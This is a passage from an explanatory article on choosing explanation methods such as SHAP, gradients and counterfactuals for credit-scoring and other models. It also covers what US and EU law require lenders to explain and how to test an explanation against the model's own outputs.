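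The lender's rule uses income, but income gets zero in the last three rows because the applicant and the reference have the same income. Similarly, a lender that always chose a reference of the same age as the applicant would always report zero for age, even if its model penalised older applicants.

Merrick and Taly tried two references on a model trained on LendingClub data to predict default risk. The model predicted a risk of 0.28 for a high-income borrower, which was above the lender's cut-off and led to a refusal.

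| Feature | Compared with all applicants (average risk 0.14) | Compared with accepted applicants (average risk 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Both columns have the same leading feature, but three features that seem irrelevant in the first count against the borrower in the second.

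Averaging over many reference cases can hide a feature's influence on a prediction, even when the reference is sensible. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for one prediction, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet when they compared the prediction with one reference case at a time, the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons. Its average was small because its positive and negative attributions cancelled out. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping reference cases that give similar attributions and reporting an average for each group.

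In one climate example, changing the foil changed which regions the attributions highlighted. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study of a network that estimates the global average temperature from a temperature map. With a reference of 0°C everywhere, the attributions highlighted the tropics and subtropics, which are warm in any year. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the reference, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, where the difference from the pre-industrial climate most affected the network's estimate. Both results are correct, but only the second helps someone asking about global warming.

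### Matching questions to methods

SHAP is the wrong tool for the many questions about a model that don't concern how far its output is from a reference. The table lists eight common questions, with answers for the applicant whose offer of 1 was below the minimum of 3.

| Question | Suitable method | Answer in the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Why this score and not a typical one? | SHAP with a chosen reference | Against (2, 4): income +1, collateral −2 |
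| What happens if this input moves slightly? | Gradient, or a small change and a rerun | Income: nothing. Collateral: the offer moves one for one |
| What change would reverse the decision? | Counterfactual explanation | Raise collateral from 1 to 3 |
| Which facts alone guarantee it? | Minimal sufficient set | Collateral of 1 guarantees refusal |
| How do predictions vary with this feature overall? | Partial dependence plot | The average offer is 1.5 at an income of 2, and 2.5 at an income of 5 |
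| Does the model use this feature at all? | Change only that feature, for many inputs | Yes: raising income from 2 to 5 at collateral of 4 doubles the offer |
| Is this feature a proxy for another? | Predict one feature from the other | 90% of applicants with an income of 5 have collateral of 1 |
| What causes the outcome in the world? | Experiment or causal study | The rule contains no evidence about repayment |

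**Why not a typical score?** SHAP suits this question because its attributions add up to exactly the difference between the model's score and a typical one. The main risk is that a reader mistakes a feature's attribution for the effect of changing that feature alone.

A gradient directly measures how a small change in an input affects the prediction. For decision trees, the analyst has to rerun the model with slightly changed inputs instead. Neither method supports a claim about large changes.

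Counterfactual explanations suit the question of what someone could change to reverse a decision, because the model has already produced the better outcome for the suggested input. Kumar and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, and note that Ustun and colleagues later restricted the search to features that people can change. The advice can still fail. Someone who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment, which the model may count against them, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time they reapply.

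**Guarantees.** A sufficient set fits when someone wants to know which feature values guaranteed the outcome. The answer depends on which outcome must be guaranteed. For example, collateral of 1 guarantees an offer below 3, but not an offer of exactly 1.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a related example, in which beetles grow long wings only at certain temperatures and only if they have at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, temperature belongs to every minimal sufficient set and each mutation to only one, so people prefer temperature as the explanation. If the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation and at the wrong temperature, the Shapley values would be 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. These values also rank temperature first, but they don't show that long wings can't grow without the right temperature. With hundreds of features, however, a minimal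 sufficient set may be too long to be useful.

**Overall patterns.** To draw a partial dependence plot, an analyst sets one feature to the same value in every row, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. In the lending example, raising income from 2 to 5 raises the average prediction by 1. But the prediction rises by 2 for the half of past applicants with collateral of 4, and doesn't change for the other half. Plotting a separate curve for each applicant would show this difference. Like marginal SHAP, partial dependence also relies on predictions for unrealistic combinations of feature values. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, gives the example of a model that has to make a prediction for a one-year-old who is six feet tall.

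If changing only one feature ever changes the output, the model uses that feature, but unchanged outputs do not prove that it doesn't. Inspecting the model can sometimes settle the question. For instance, a tree-based model does not use a feature if none of its trees split on it.

**Proxies.** Conditional SHAP can hint at a proxy but does not show which of two related features the model uses. In Merrick and Taly's example, a removal company's model recommends every man and no women, yet conditional SHAP gives a man who lifts well equal credit for his sex and his lifting. It is clearer to check first how well the other features predict the sensitive one, and then test separately which features the model responds to. If the other features predict it well, the model could reconstruct the sensitive feature but may not do so.

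**Causes in the world.** An explanation of a model cannot by itself show what causes an outcome in the world. To find out whether more collateral makes borrowers more likely to repay, a lender would have to vary its collateral requirements experimentally or use data that allow a causal comparison.

### A test on a system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues tested whether different kinds of method estimate the same thing, using Lorenz-63, a system whose behaviour they could calculate exactly. It consists of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. Its state, given by three numbers, loops around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Near the centre, a tiny change in the state can determine which lobe it enters next.

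The researchers trained a neural network to predict the state a short time ahead, and its predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variation in new data. They then applied seven explanation methods to the network. From the equations alone, they calculated three yardsticks:

- the derivative of the later state with respect to each variable, to match the gradient
- that derivative times the variable's current value, to match gradient × input and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through a network's layers
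- the derivatives accumulated along a path from a reference, to match Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The methods formed the same three groups. With one version of layer-wise relevance propagation excluded, attribution sizes had correlations of 0.86–0.99 with the matching yardstick but only 0.19–0.33 with the others. When the comparison included signs as well as sizes, the gradient was almost uncorrelated with the methods in the second group.

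The high scores are expected, because each yardstick uses its methods' own formula and the network was very accurate. The low scores are more informative, because they reflect differences in the quantities the three groups measure. The yardsticks come from the true equations, so the groups would disagree even if the network were perfect.

The study also found that accurate predictions did not guarantee realistic explanations. The network forecast best in the stable lobes, but most methods agreed least with their own benchmarks there. Higgs and colleagues suggest that small errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can learn the wrong derivatives and still forecast well. Part of the pattern may also come from how they measured agreement, which was by comparing the directions of two sets of derivatives. An error of a given size changes the direction less where the true derivatives are large,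 as they tend to be in the unstable region.

### What the law asks lenders to explain

The law can also determine which question an explanation must answer. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit-scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, each gap, including its sign, equals the factor's marginal SHAP value with that group as the reference.

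SHAP therefore answers the American question well for additive models. For other models, it has to divide the effects of interactions among the features involved. The commentary doesn't mention SHAP, but it allows other methods that give substantially similar results. Conditional SHAP is risky because it can name a feature the model ignores, and the reasons must be factors the system actually scored. The reasons can also depend on the reference group. A lender that listed three reasons for the LendingClub refusal would include the debt-to-income ratio if it compared the borrower with accepted applicants, but would have no clear third reason if it used all applicants. The commentary does not require lenders to tell people how a factor counted against them or what would reverse the decision.

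These duties remain in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn its guidance on applying them to AI, but the withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against relying on the reasons in its sample forms when these were not the real reasons. That circular is also on the list of withdrawn documents published by Forvis Mazars (2025). NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

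Two later rules did not change these notices. The Bureau amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the three main changes concern disparate impact (policies that disadvantage a group without explicitly targeting it), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. A second rule, of 1 May 2026, dropped what the CFPB called "denial-reason data" from the data that lenders report about small-business loans, not from what they tell applicants.

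European law calls for something closer to a counterfactual explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

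SHAP values alone answer this poorly. For the cautious lender's applicant, +0.45 and −1.05 don't show how different data would have affected the outcome. A short letter would do better: "We offer the smaller of the amounts that your income and your collateral support. You would have qualified if your collateral had supported £30,000. A higher income would have made no difference." The applicant could use this to challenge a wrong valuation. That fits the purpose of the right, which the law firm CMS describes as letting people seek human review, give their view and contest the decision.

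Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for significant adverse decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. SHAP can help explain the main elements, but it doesn't show the system's role, such as whether an employee could overrule the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

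The starting date of the right in Article 86 is now less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the same definition of high-risk, so applicants may find the right hard to use before that date.

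### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Some researchers propose avoiding the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be just as complex, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. That is a serious fault in decisions about liberty or credit if nobody knows which inputs those are.

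The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough, and Rudin maintained that they often are when the data are tables of meaningful features. In one example, a short list of rules using only age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give a reason to expect such results: many different models often fit the same data almost equally well (the Rashomon effect), so a developer can look for a readable one among them. They also cite a later paper by Rudin and colleagues for the point that when people can understand a model, they can understand its flaws too.

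For example, attribution methods disagree widely about how to divide the cautious lender's offer between income and collateral. A person who can read the lender's rule, "the smaller of the two amounts", doesn't need to divide the offer, because they can work out what any applicant would be offered.

However, nobody has a short, readable rule that writes text or recognises faces as well as a large neural network, and even for tabular data a more complex model is sometimes slightly more accurate. People can also misjudge a model they can read. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people predicted a simple, visible model's outputs better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes. In C-203/22 the Court held that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, so a lender with a readable model would still have to explain it in terms the applicant could follow.

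In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher answered the charge that simplified explanations are mere rationalisations by pointing out that scientists gain real understanding from models they know to be partly false. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, yet it helps explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. On this view, a linear surrogate can misrepresent how a neural network works and still help someone understand its behaviour.

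This is a good reply to the claim that an inaccurate explanation must be worthless, but it doesn't justify any particular explanation. Physicists know from measurement roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressures. A person who receives a LIME or SHAP chart usually doesn't know when the explanation fails. Rudin's objection therefore still applies wherever nobody has checked the limits of a simplified explanation.

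### Testing an explanation by its predictions

Anyone who can run the model can check those limits by writing down what the explanation implies about the model's output for some new inputs, then running the model on those inputs and comparing. Sheh distinguishes a "justification", which covers only the decision already made, from a "teaching" explanation, which also lets people predict other decisions within stated bounds. Sheh classes SHAP as a justification, so any general lesson a reader draws from SHAP values needs its own test.

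Suppose two analysts make testable statements about the cautious lender's decision. One uses the gradient at (5, 1) to explain it as "the offer equals the collateral-based amount". The other reads the SHAP values of +1 and −2, calculated against (2, 4), as the effect of each feature by itself.

| Statement | Input tested | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer equals the collateral-based amount | (5, 2) | 2 | 2 |
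| | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| | (3, 6) | 6 | 3 |
| This income adds 1 to a typical applicant's offer | (5, 4) | 3 | 4 |
| This collateral takes 2 from a typical applicant's offer | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The first statement holds until collateral exceeds income, so the analyst can keep it and add that limit. The SHAP values are correct, but the other two statements fail because each value is an average over the orders in which features can be added.

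The analyst should choose the inputs before seeing the outputs, and should include some that were not used to build the explanation, since a surrogate usually fits its own samples well. Realistic inputs matter most if the explanation is meant for real applicants. The analyst should also compare the results with a simple guess, such as "the offer will not change", because an explanation that predicts no better than that adds nothing. With many features, searching for joint effects soon takes too many model runs, but checking a specific statement takes far fewer. For example, one run at (5, 3) is enough to check the lender's promise that collateral supporting £30,000 would have secured the loan.
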